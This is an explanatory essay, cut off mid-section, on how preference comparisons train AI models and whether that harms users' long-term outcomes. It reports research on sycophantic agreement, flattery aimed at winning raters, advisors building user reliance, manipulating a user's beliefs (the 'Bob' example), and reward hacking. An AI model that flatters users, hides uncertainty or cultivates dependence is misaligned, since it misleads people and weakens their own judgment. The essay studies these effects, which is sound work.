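# Single-Session Preference Comparisons and Users' Long-Term Outcomes

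## How preference comparisons are collected and used

One stage of training for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude uses preference comparisons, which are judgments of which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Someone makes each comparison during a single session, before the reply has had any lasting effect on the person who asked. Researchers have begun to ask whether training on these comparisons affects users later, for instance by leaving them dependent on the AI or less able to work without it.

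In an example comparison, a student asks an assistant for help with a mechanics problem. In reply A, the assistant works through the problem to the answer. In reply B, it points out that energy is conserved and asks the student to write down the energy at the top of the slope. A rater reads both and chooses A. Another rater might well choose B, and the method does not specify in advance which reply is better.

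### From a click to a different model

The click on A enters a dataset as a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which scores replies as raters would (some papers call it a preference model). It is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out one number for a whole reply instead of predicting the next word. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard way to get from clicks to numbers is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

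P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if A scores two points higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score therefore does not measure how much a reply benefits anyone.

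Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the untrained reward model scores the hint one point above the full solution, it gives the rater's choice of the full solution a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the full solution one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.31. A single choice changes the scores very little, but over a large dataset the reward model learns whatever features of the text tend to predict raters' choices, which may be correctness, completeness, tone or length.

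*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of preference comparisons to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of replies to compare. In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models trained on all but one group's rankings predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the left-out group's choices 70% of the time.

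The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt, y is the assistant's reply, and KL measures how far the assistant's habits of reply have moved from where they started. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and an assistant that chases its scores too hard ends up with replies that score well and are bad. For InstructGPT, each round of this training consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score, and then it ended. Nothing that came after the reply could enter the score.

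Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but replaces each score with a quantity computed from the assistant itself:

β · log(probability of the reply under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

Training on the student's comparison therefore widens the gap between the full solution and the hint, but does not necessarily make the full solution more probable. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected reply's further, and that researchers do not know exactly what becomes more probable instead. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning, meaning any training that makes a model produce replies that raters, users or a reward model score higher.

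### Who judges, and what they see

The rater in the example could be a contractor, a user or another AI model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and they mostly judged replies to prompts that other people had written. They had to infer what the writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors may have been wrong. Such a contractor cannot tell whether the student has an exam on Friday or only needs the number. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

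In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers write the prompts as well as compare the replies. A worker chatted with the model, saw two replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. This method puts the rater closer to a user's position, though someone paid to ask for help may have no real stake in the answer. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Workers could also record how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight in training.

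Ordinary users supply ratings too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two replies side by side and asked which they prefer, and the public website Arena relies on such votes. Some developers train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Lambert's lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, list as an open question whether the labels people give at work reflect the preferences of the people who use the product.

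Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human rater and less than a cent from a leading AI model. Lambert also describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but systematically biased. An AI judge reads the same two texts as a human rater and has no more information about how either will affect the student.

Ratings also differ in how much of a conversation they cover. The simplest comparison is between two replies to one prompt. In a longer conversation, the rater usually compares two versions of the last reply, with everything before it as context, or compares replies at every turn, as Anthropic's workers did. A rating of the whole conversation can capture problems that a comparison of single replies misses, such as a student who is still confused after the fifth hint. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one reply without an alternative,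 and comes only from users who choose to click. All of these are immediate ratings, meaning that people give them during the session or at its end.

### What the label leaves out

The full solution and the hint may have different effects after the session. A student given the full solution may hand in correct homework but fail the exam, while a student given the hint may struggle for an hour and pass, or the exam results may be reversed. The rater chooses between the replies before any of this happens. A contractor will never experience the outcome, and a student rating the replies would experience it only after choosing.

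A preference label can reflect a rater's prediction about later outcomes. A rater who has taught physics, for example, may choose the hint because students tend to learn more that way. Raters can also be instructed to reason like this. But the label cannot record the actual outcome, and the dataset is not corrected later if the prediction proves wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked contractors to mark replies as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. They replaced it with narrower questions that a reader can answer from the text, such as whether the reply contains violent content or gives harmful advice. For the training data, they told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed this priority for the final evaluation.

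In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation with an AI when it ends and again when a related event occurs, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations received a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants attributed this to checking other sources rather than to the passing of time. With eight participants and a p-value so close to the usual threshold, this is only weak evidence that early and late opinions differ. The second rating also measures the user's opinion of the reply, not what happened to the user. Collecting later ratings for training is one of several proposed remedies, but training can still affect outcomes that no rater records, through traits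 that raters reward.

### Other sources of training by 2026

Human preference comparisons were central to training in 2022, but by 2026 they are one influence among several. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly this way and used preference reward models only in a final round, alongside additional checkable tasks.

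Training can also draw on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a stated principle. A model then uses such a principle to pick the better of two replies, and its picks train a reward model as human choices would. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies. Developers also have AI judges grade replies against a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt.

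Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

An assistant's behaviour does not show which part of its training produced it. If an assistant in 2026 gives students finished solutions, human raters may have taught it to, but so may an automatic checker, since a program that tests for the right final answer would pass a full solution and fail a hint. A written principle about tutoring could instead train the assistant to give hints.

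### The later outcomes

A later outcome is an effect on the user that appears after the session. Four of these outcomes concern researchers most, and they require different measurements.

A user is dependent on an AI when they keep seeking it out, or feel distressed without it, in ways that its benefits to them do not explain. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since a programmer may use an assistant all day because it saves hours. Researchers can ask people whether they have tried and failed to cut down, or whether they feel distressed when the AI is unavailable. They can also observe behaviour, such as whether people keep choosing the AI after they stop enjoying it or benefiting from it. Overreliance, by contrast, means accepting AI output or help when one's own judgment or another source would serve better. An experimenter can observe it within a session by planting bad advice and counting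 how many people take it.

Skill loss means performing worse without AI after using it, and it includes never acquiring a skill because the AI did the work. Measuring it requires testing people without the AI and comparing their results with those of similar people who practised without it or with a different version. Scores earned with the AI's help don't measure skill loss. The timing of the test also matters, because results ten minutes after practice can differ from results a month later.

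A habit is a tendency to turn to the AI automatically, in response to a cue such as a blank page, before deciding whether it would help. It is not harmful in itself. Researchers can use questionnaires to measure how automatic the behaviour feels, and usage logs to see whether it persists after they stop asking participants to use the AI. Logs alone cannot distinguish a habit from a sensible choice that someone makes anew each time.

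Researchers measure changes in wellbeing with questionnaires on loneliness, mood and life satisfaction, given before and after a period of use. They sometimes also measure how much time people spend with others. Questionnaire scores vary with the seasons and exam periods, so a before-and-after difference is weak evidence of an effect without a comparison group.

### The three steps of the claim

The claim that preference comparisons worsen users' later outcomes breaks into three steps:

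1. Immediate ratings favour some trait in replies.
2. Preference tuning strengthens that trait in the model.
3. The trait worsens later outcomes.

The trait might be a readiness to give finished solutions, or sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Any of the steps can fail. Raters may prefer hints. Other training may keep tuning from changing the trait. Students who read full solutions may learn at least as much as those who struggle. Some traits that raters like, such as clear explanation, may also benefit users in the long term.

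No single kind of study in common use covers all of this.

| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of user ratings or of a reward model | Step 1 | Whether training on those ratings changes a model |
| Training experiment that tunes one starting model on different ratings | Step 2 | What the trait does to people |
| One-session experiment with people | Step 1, and early signs of step 3 in a test without the AI | Whether the effect lasts |
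| Randomised trial over weeks, with versions of an AI that differ in the trait | Step 3 | Whether preference tuning produces the trait |
| Randomised trial over weeks, AI against no AI | Whether using the AI changes the outcome | Which trait is responsible, if any |
| Panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly | Whether use and outcome move together | Which of them causes the other |
| Case report | Whether a harm can follow use at all | How common it is, and what caused it |

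Much of the public argument relies on the last three rows, which help show whether AI harms people but hardly help show whether preference tuning is the reason. Even good evidence for every step supports the whole argument only if it concerns the same trait. For example, proof that raters like flattery and proof that an AI's claims of affection make people lonelier would not together show that preference tuning makes people lonelier. The most direct test would randomly assign people to two models that differ only in their preference tuning and follow them for weeks or months.

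## How training can change an outcome that raters never see

Preference tuning changes how often a model gives each kind of reply. If the replies that become more common affect people differently from the ones they replace, later outcomes change, even though nobody recorded them. Whether those outcomes improve or worsen depends on how raters' scores relate to later outcomes among the replies the model might give.

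### The covariance rule

For a single prompt, such as the student's mechanics problem, let r be the reward model's score for a reply, and let L be the later outcome for the person who receives it, such as an exam mark or a wellbeing score. Higher values of L are better for that person.

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. If training finds the exact maximum, each reply ends up with

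new probability = starting probability × exp(b·r) / Z

Here b is 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a larger b, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives DPO by solving the same equation for r. At b = 0 the result is the starting model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as b grows without limit, the result is pure reward maximisation, but only over replies the starting model could already give.

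The average of L under the tuned model is a fraction. Its numerator adds up, over all replies, the starting probability × exp(b·r) × L. Its denominator is the same sum without L, which is Z. Differentiating exp(b·r) with respect to b multiplies it by r, so the quotient rule gives

rate of change of average L = average of (r × L) − (average of r) × (average of L)

where every average runs over the replies of the model at its current b. The right-hand side is the covariance of r and L. It is positive if high-scoring replies tend to have good later outcomes, and negative if they tend to have bad ones.

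Suppose the full solution has r = 1 and L = −1, the hint has r = 0 and L = +1, and the starting model gives each half the time. Average L starts at 0 and the covariance is −0.5, so average L falls as soon as tuning begins. At b = 2, the full solution has weight e², or 7.39, against 1 for the hint. Its probability is then 0.88, and average L is −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76. The covariance has shrunk to −0.21 because the model now seldom gives hints, which leaves little probability to shift to the full solution.

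Suppose instead that students learn more from worked solutions, so that L is +1 for the full solution and −1 for the hint. The raters make the same choices, so training produces the same model, which gives the full solution with probability 0.88. But average L now rises from 0 to +0.76 instead of falling, even though the comparison data are identical.

Training can also leave average L unchanged. Suppose raters care only about layout, and the starting model gives four replies equally often: a tidy solution, a tidy hint, an untidy solution and an untidy hint. Tidy replies have r = 1 and untidy ones r = 0. At b = 2, each tidy reply has probability 0.44 and each untidy one 0.06. Solutions and hints are still equally common, so average L is still 0.

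Average L can rise early in training and fall later, because the covariance between r and L depends on the current model. This happens in the example if we add a muddled reply with r = 0 and L = −1, give the hint r = 1 and L = +1, and give the full solution r = 3 and L = −1. If their starting probabilities are 50%, 49% and 1%, average L starts at −0.02. It rises to +0.31 at b = 1, as hints replace muddled replies, then falls to −0.11 at b = 2 and −0.78 at b = 3, as the full solution becomes more common. Measuring L only after light tuning, at b = 1, would therefore show an improvement.

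Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version of the rule for the whole change rather than its rate. Their result holds for any bounded property of a reply, so it applies to L even if nobody measures L. They also warn that strong tuning can cause reversals like the one above, in which rare replies with very high scores determine the outcome.

The Price equation (1970) is a similar rule in evolutionary biology. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) explains that the average of a trait rises across a generation if the trait covaries positively with fitness, and falls if it covaries negatively. The equation also has a second term, for changes in the trait within each subpopulation. The derivation above has no such term because it treats each reply's effect as fixed, but the hundredth full solution may affect a student differently from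 the first.

With many prompts, the rule applies to each one separately, and the total change is the average of those changes. Tuning selects among replies to the same prompt, so if people who ask for recipes give higher ratings than people who ask about debt, and are also happier a month later, that correlation doesn't affect the model. Evidence about the covariance has to come from different replies to the same prompt.

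Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, which, unlike L, is visible in the text. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the top-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the rule describes how optimising a score changes a trait, but the experiment did not follow any users.

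### How a later outcome can still reach the label

The rule does not explain why r and L would covary. Raters can respond to L indirectly by forecasting it, by rewarding features of the text that tend to accompany it, or by following instructions from someone who has thought about it.

Even an accurate forecast may not change a rater's preference if the rater gives it too little weight. Suppose a rater scores a reply by its immediate appeal plus k times a forecast of L. The full solution has an appeal of 1 and the hint an appeal of 0, the outcomes are still −1 for the full solution and +1 for the hint, and the forecast is perfect. The full solution then scores 1 − k and the hint scores k, so the rater prefers the hint only if k is above one half. A rater who predicts the exam result exactly but gives it a weight of 0.3 still trains the model towards full solutions.

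Forecasts are often guesswork, too, which is why OpenAI dropped its question about potential harm. Training can make them worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that RLHF may lead a model to win over its raters by flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient information. A tuned model would then give more of exactly those replies whose consequences raters overestimate. Letting people rate replies to their own questions would give the rater more information, but Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it also makes the reward more sycophantic, since people who share the misconception in a prompt tend to prefer replies that repeat it. (Researchers have also compared training on forecasts with training on ratings that people give once they know the consequences.)

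Raters can improve a long-term outcome without predicting it if they prefer visible traits that tend to lead to it. A rater who prefers correct, clear explanations may be helping a student do better on next month's exam without thinking about it. Most of the long-term benefit of preference tuning, if there is any, probably arises this way. It fails when the trait doesn't lead to the outcome for some users. For example, a finished solution may serve a working engineer well and a student badly. It can also fail when tuning makes the model behave in ways that the starting model rarely or never did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that a correlation between a proxy score and the true goal, measured on a starting model's behaviour, puts no constraint on behaviour that the starting model never shows. Rare behaviour poses nearly the same problem,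 because it hardly affects the measured correlation but can dominate after tuning.

Counting the pairings in which raters prefer a trait can also mislead here, because Bradley-Terry scores work in log-odds, which give lopsided comparisons much more weight than close ones. If agreeing replies win 55% of the time in each of 22 pairings but 1% of the time in one other, the average score favours correction, because the one heavy loss outweighs all the narrow wins.

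Written instructions can bring in knowledge that individual raters lack. A developer could tell raters, or an AI judge, to prefer hints when the user appears to be doing homework. The instruction helps only if its author is right about what students need and the text shows that the user is a student. Even then, methods based on written principles mostly judge isolated outputs, as Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. A single full solution to a mechanics problem is harmless, so a judge who sees only one reply has no grounds to object to it, even if it is the two hundredth that the student has received.

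Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, think that these routes are too weak in practice. They argue that short-term feedback rewards reassurance and effortless completion, to the detriment of skill, relationships and agency. *Position* (2026), a call to optimise language models for users' well-being, similarly argues that single-session labels for emotional support give too much weight to soothing the user and keeping the conversation smooth. Both arguments amount to a claim that the covariance is negative. Much of the literature that Denton and colleagues cite is about what happens to people who use AI, and such evidence cannot establish that claim. They acknowledge that alignment methods are not the only cause of the harms they describe.

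### When people choose what they would rather not want

Even a rater who is also the user and knows everything relevant may choose badly by their own standards. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a guest emptying a bowl of crisps at a party. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, but the guest may have wanted someone to take it away.

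Their model splits a person into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and treats the preferences of system 2 as what the person actually wants. The person works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, system 1 reaches for the next one with probability p, which the researchers call the moreishness of the content. Only when system 1 does not react can system 2 decide whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. For people who visit at all, this gives

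expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

In each formula the first term covers the items the person wants and the second covers those they consume after they have had enough. System 2 anticipates all of this, and stays away entirely if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising moreishness has the following effect:

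| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length sees use triple and then collapse. It could also have reached six items per session with content that held people's genuine interest for longer (q = 5/6, p = 0), and the benefit would then have been 12. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to distinguish them.

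Moreishness is not always bad in this model. If v rises from 3 towards 5 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5 before it declines. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as possible.

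In AI training, the two-system model applies most directly to choices by ordinary users. A tired student choosing between two homework replies at midnight may well click on impulse, whereas a contractor comparing the same replies for a stranger has little impulse to indulge and does not decide whether to continue the session. If the student does click on impulse, r records what system 1 likes. The effect of tuning on what system 2 wants then depends, again, on how the two covary, which more clicks of the same kind cannot measure.

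Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys, which could ask people how satisfied they were with a session or how long they had wanted to spend. Even a small number of responses could show whether satisfaction rises with engagement. But a survey at the end of a session is still an immediate rating. Their model also assumes that past use does not change what a person enjoys or can do, so it explains regret better than dependence or skill loss.

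### Why a short horizon can protect users

There is a strong argument that single-session ratings are safer than the alternatives. Suppose a reply leaves a student less able to do mechanics alone, so the student comes back every evening. In single-turn training, those later visits cannot raise the reply's score. A reply that creates dependence therefore has no advantage over an equally pleasing reply that does not, so training does not reward dependence itself.

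A reward for retention would create that pressure. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which concerns a recommender system for image posts, defines its ideal reward as 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time window, and 0 otherwise. With that reward, a tutoring system would receive a 1 whether a student returned because the tutor was excellent or because they could no longer manage alone. Denton and colleagues report that recommender developers moved from clicks to retention partly to capture longer-term value, and that retention targets often failed to reduce harms such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. Measuring over a longer period is no improvement if the developer is measuring continued use.

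Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculated when an AI advisor has an incentive to build reliance. In the model, the advisor receives approval in each round, and a user who relies on it more gives more approval. The advisor can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. With Oberman's illustrative numbers, the second option lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round, with each round weighted 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round adds at most 0.097 in later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, it adds up to 0.102. The advisor therefore maximizes approval by never building reliance in a 15-round session, but by building some in a 16-round session.

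The same reward can be safe in a short session and unsafe in a long one. This matters more than the exact threshold, which depends on invented numbers and so doesn't carry over to real products. Assistants that remember users and training that spans whole conversations are both closer to the long-session case. In Oberman's model, wiping the memory often enough removes the incentive, but it also removes any benefit of the memory.

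### Where the protection gives way

Even when the training formula has a short horizon, the whole training process may not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their performance by changing their users instead of serving them better. It calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm does not act on it. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive.

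One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Cooperation stands for any investment in the future, including an unwelcome one such as making users easier to please. An agent that learns only from its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread through large populations, although each agent still learned only from its current reward. Agents that had recently cooperated were getting higher rewards when the replacements were chosen, so they were more likely to be copied.

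The incentive also appeared without selection between agents. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled into cooperating in three of five runs with its horizon set to a single step. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Adding population-based training made its predictions more accurate sooner, and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Because they had built the possibility of such change into the simulation, the result shows that selection can amplify the effect, but not how often this happens in real products. Their remedy, rotating agents between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own investments, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

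AI developers also choose between versions of a model, and that choice can depend on how users behave beyond a single session. For example, a developer might train every version on single-session ratings and then release whichever one brings back the most users. This could favor a version that happens to create more dependence, even though no individual reply was rewarded for creating it.

Carroll and colleagues show that lengthening the horizon can remove a protection. They model people whose judgments change, partly because of what an AI does to them. In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first push at −100, but once converted he rates each further push at +100. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore leaves Bob alone, but from the third step onwards, influencing him yields more total reward than leaving him alone. They prove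 that, in a simple class of cases, changing someone is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it.

Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system trained only to maximize the immediate reward always shows it, while one trained over a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, a student may be pleased with a full solution tonight but disappointed with it after the exam. A rating collected during the session can't capture that disappointment, but a longer horizon would help if the student's later ratings reflected it.

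A user's eventual satisfaction might not reflect their long-term outcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to change her diet, and she would still end up satisfied. They consider eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing judgments should count, and each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

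### Side effects and rewarded harm

The argument for short horizons concerns harm that increases reward, while the covariance rule describes harm that can arise without being rewarded. The two can be distinguished by asking what would happen to the scores if the harm were cancelled but the text of every reply stayed the same. If the scores would fall, the harm was increasing reward, and if they would not change, it is a side effect.

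In the original example, the student's failed exam is a side effect. The full solution scores 1 because raters like it, and would still score 1 if the student passed. But with a retention reward, a tutor that leaves students unable to work alone loses some of its reward if they regain that ability and stop coming back.

The two kinds of harm should look different in practice. A side effect comes with replies that people like, so training will replace a harmful reply once a harmless one scores slightly higher. Rewarded harm can persist even when it lowers approval, as in Oberman's model, where the advisor gives up some approval now to gain more later. Stronger optimisation also finds new ways to cause rewarded harm, but it causes side effects only through whatever raters already favour. A short horizon is therefore valuable protection against a system that cultivates dependence, but it does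 not help a student who is losing practice. Oberman makes the same distinction, noting that a person's unaided ability can decline through disuse even when the advisor has no incentive to cause this, and that wiping the advisor's memory does not restore the ability.

Some rating methods come closer to rewarding harm than others. If people who rely heavily on an assistant become more generous raters, their generosity cancels out in a side-by-side comparison, because it applies to both replies and Bradley-Terry scores depend only on differences. It does not cancel out in thumbs-up data, but the extra approval goes to the current reply and not to the earlier replies that built the reliance, so ordinary single-turn training still does not reward building it. However, a developer who compares two versions of an assistant by their average thumbs-up rate after a month of use would be rewarding reliance,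 even if retention is not a stated criterion.

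## Audits of user ratings and reward models

An audit of preference data tests the first step of the claim, that immediate ratings favour a trait that could plausibly harm users later. Researchers take pairs of replies that people have already compared, label each reply for the trait, and count how often raters chose the reply with more of it. They can audit a reward model the same way, using its scores instead of people's choices. Both replies answer the same prompt, as the covariance rule requires. Most of this work concerns agreement with the user and expressed uncertainty. Researchers have studied the choice between a hint and a full solution mainly through experiments with students.

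### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's crowdworker data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of crowdworkers' choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

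"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested replies to users who were wrong, since truth and agreement conflict only then. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comment. The paper compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no details. The explained correction usually beat the agreeing reply, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

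Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and the misconceptions were not their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users rating replies to their own mistakes might be more inclined to prefer replies that agree with them.

Optimising replies against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or accept a poem's attribution to the wrong poet. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, both the poem error and praise for arguments the user liked became more common.

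Because agreeing with a user is often the right response, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The study covered three datasets: the Anthropic crowdworker data, votes by users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena), and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. Many pairs of replies did not differ in agreeableness, but when they did, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

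The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

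The crowdworkers' preference for agreement was much weaker when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested, but Arena users' preference was stronger when the claim was invalid. As the stakes rose, the preference grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% among the crowdworkers. This is worrying for developers who train on votes from ordinary users. However, the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better in other ways, and these margins do not adjust for that.

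*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined a different kind of agreement, the protection of a user's self-image, by comparing preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Accepting that framing is arguably the most harmful of these behaviours, since a reply can comfort someone and still question their account of events.

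Raters favour agreement, but the preference is mostly small and depends on who is rating and whether the user is right. Experiments with people address the separate question of whether sycophantic replies harm users.

### Expressed uncertainty

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" can protect users from overreliance if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people act on hedges and how hedges affect ratings.

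They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges implies that a rater would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time.

The comparisons used to train this reward model show a much smaller penalty for hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Raters did not favour emphatic certainty either, which was slightly more common in rejected texts. These figures are not directly comparable with the reward model's scores, because a hedge makes up a much larger share of a one-line answer than of a long text. But RLHF optimises the scores, so raters' mild dislike of hedging could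 become a strong pressure against it if the reward model exaggerates that dislike.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people act on hedges in a trivia game with 25 people in each condition. In one condition, players saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They looked up about 90% of hedged answers. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge has much the same effect as claiming to be certain.

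In the other conditions, players faced 50 questions and got feedback on each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the AI's confidence was accurate throughout, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Players who saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions averaged only 86% on the last 30, although the AI's confidence was accurate by then. Players who had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%. Overconfidence can therefore affect people's decisions after it has stopped, at least for another 30 questions in the same sitting. This is early evidence for the third step of the claim, and it concerns the same trait as the evidence from ratings.

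The bias against hedging persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark and the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. All five favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer cut the models' accuracy in choosing it by an average of 22.6%. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar bias towards certainty in another reward model and in a language model trained with DPO.

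Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They found the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before each model computed its score. Each model then gave higher scores to direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly, and to hedged answers on questions it had ranked incorrectly. Sycophancy was harder to remove this way, possibly because it overlaps with qualities that make a reply good.

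Developers can also overcorrect a bias. The OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, and developers of several newer models curated the training data to prevent this. Those models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model's biases therefore reflect developers' choices about data as well as raters' tastes.

### Sycophancy from earlier training

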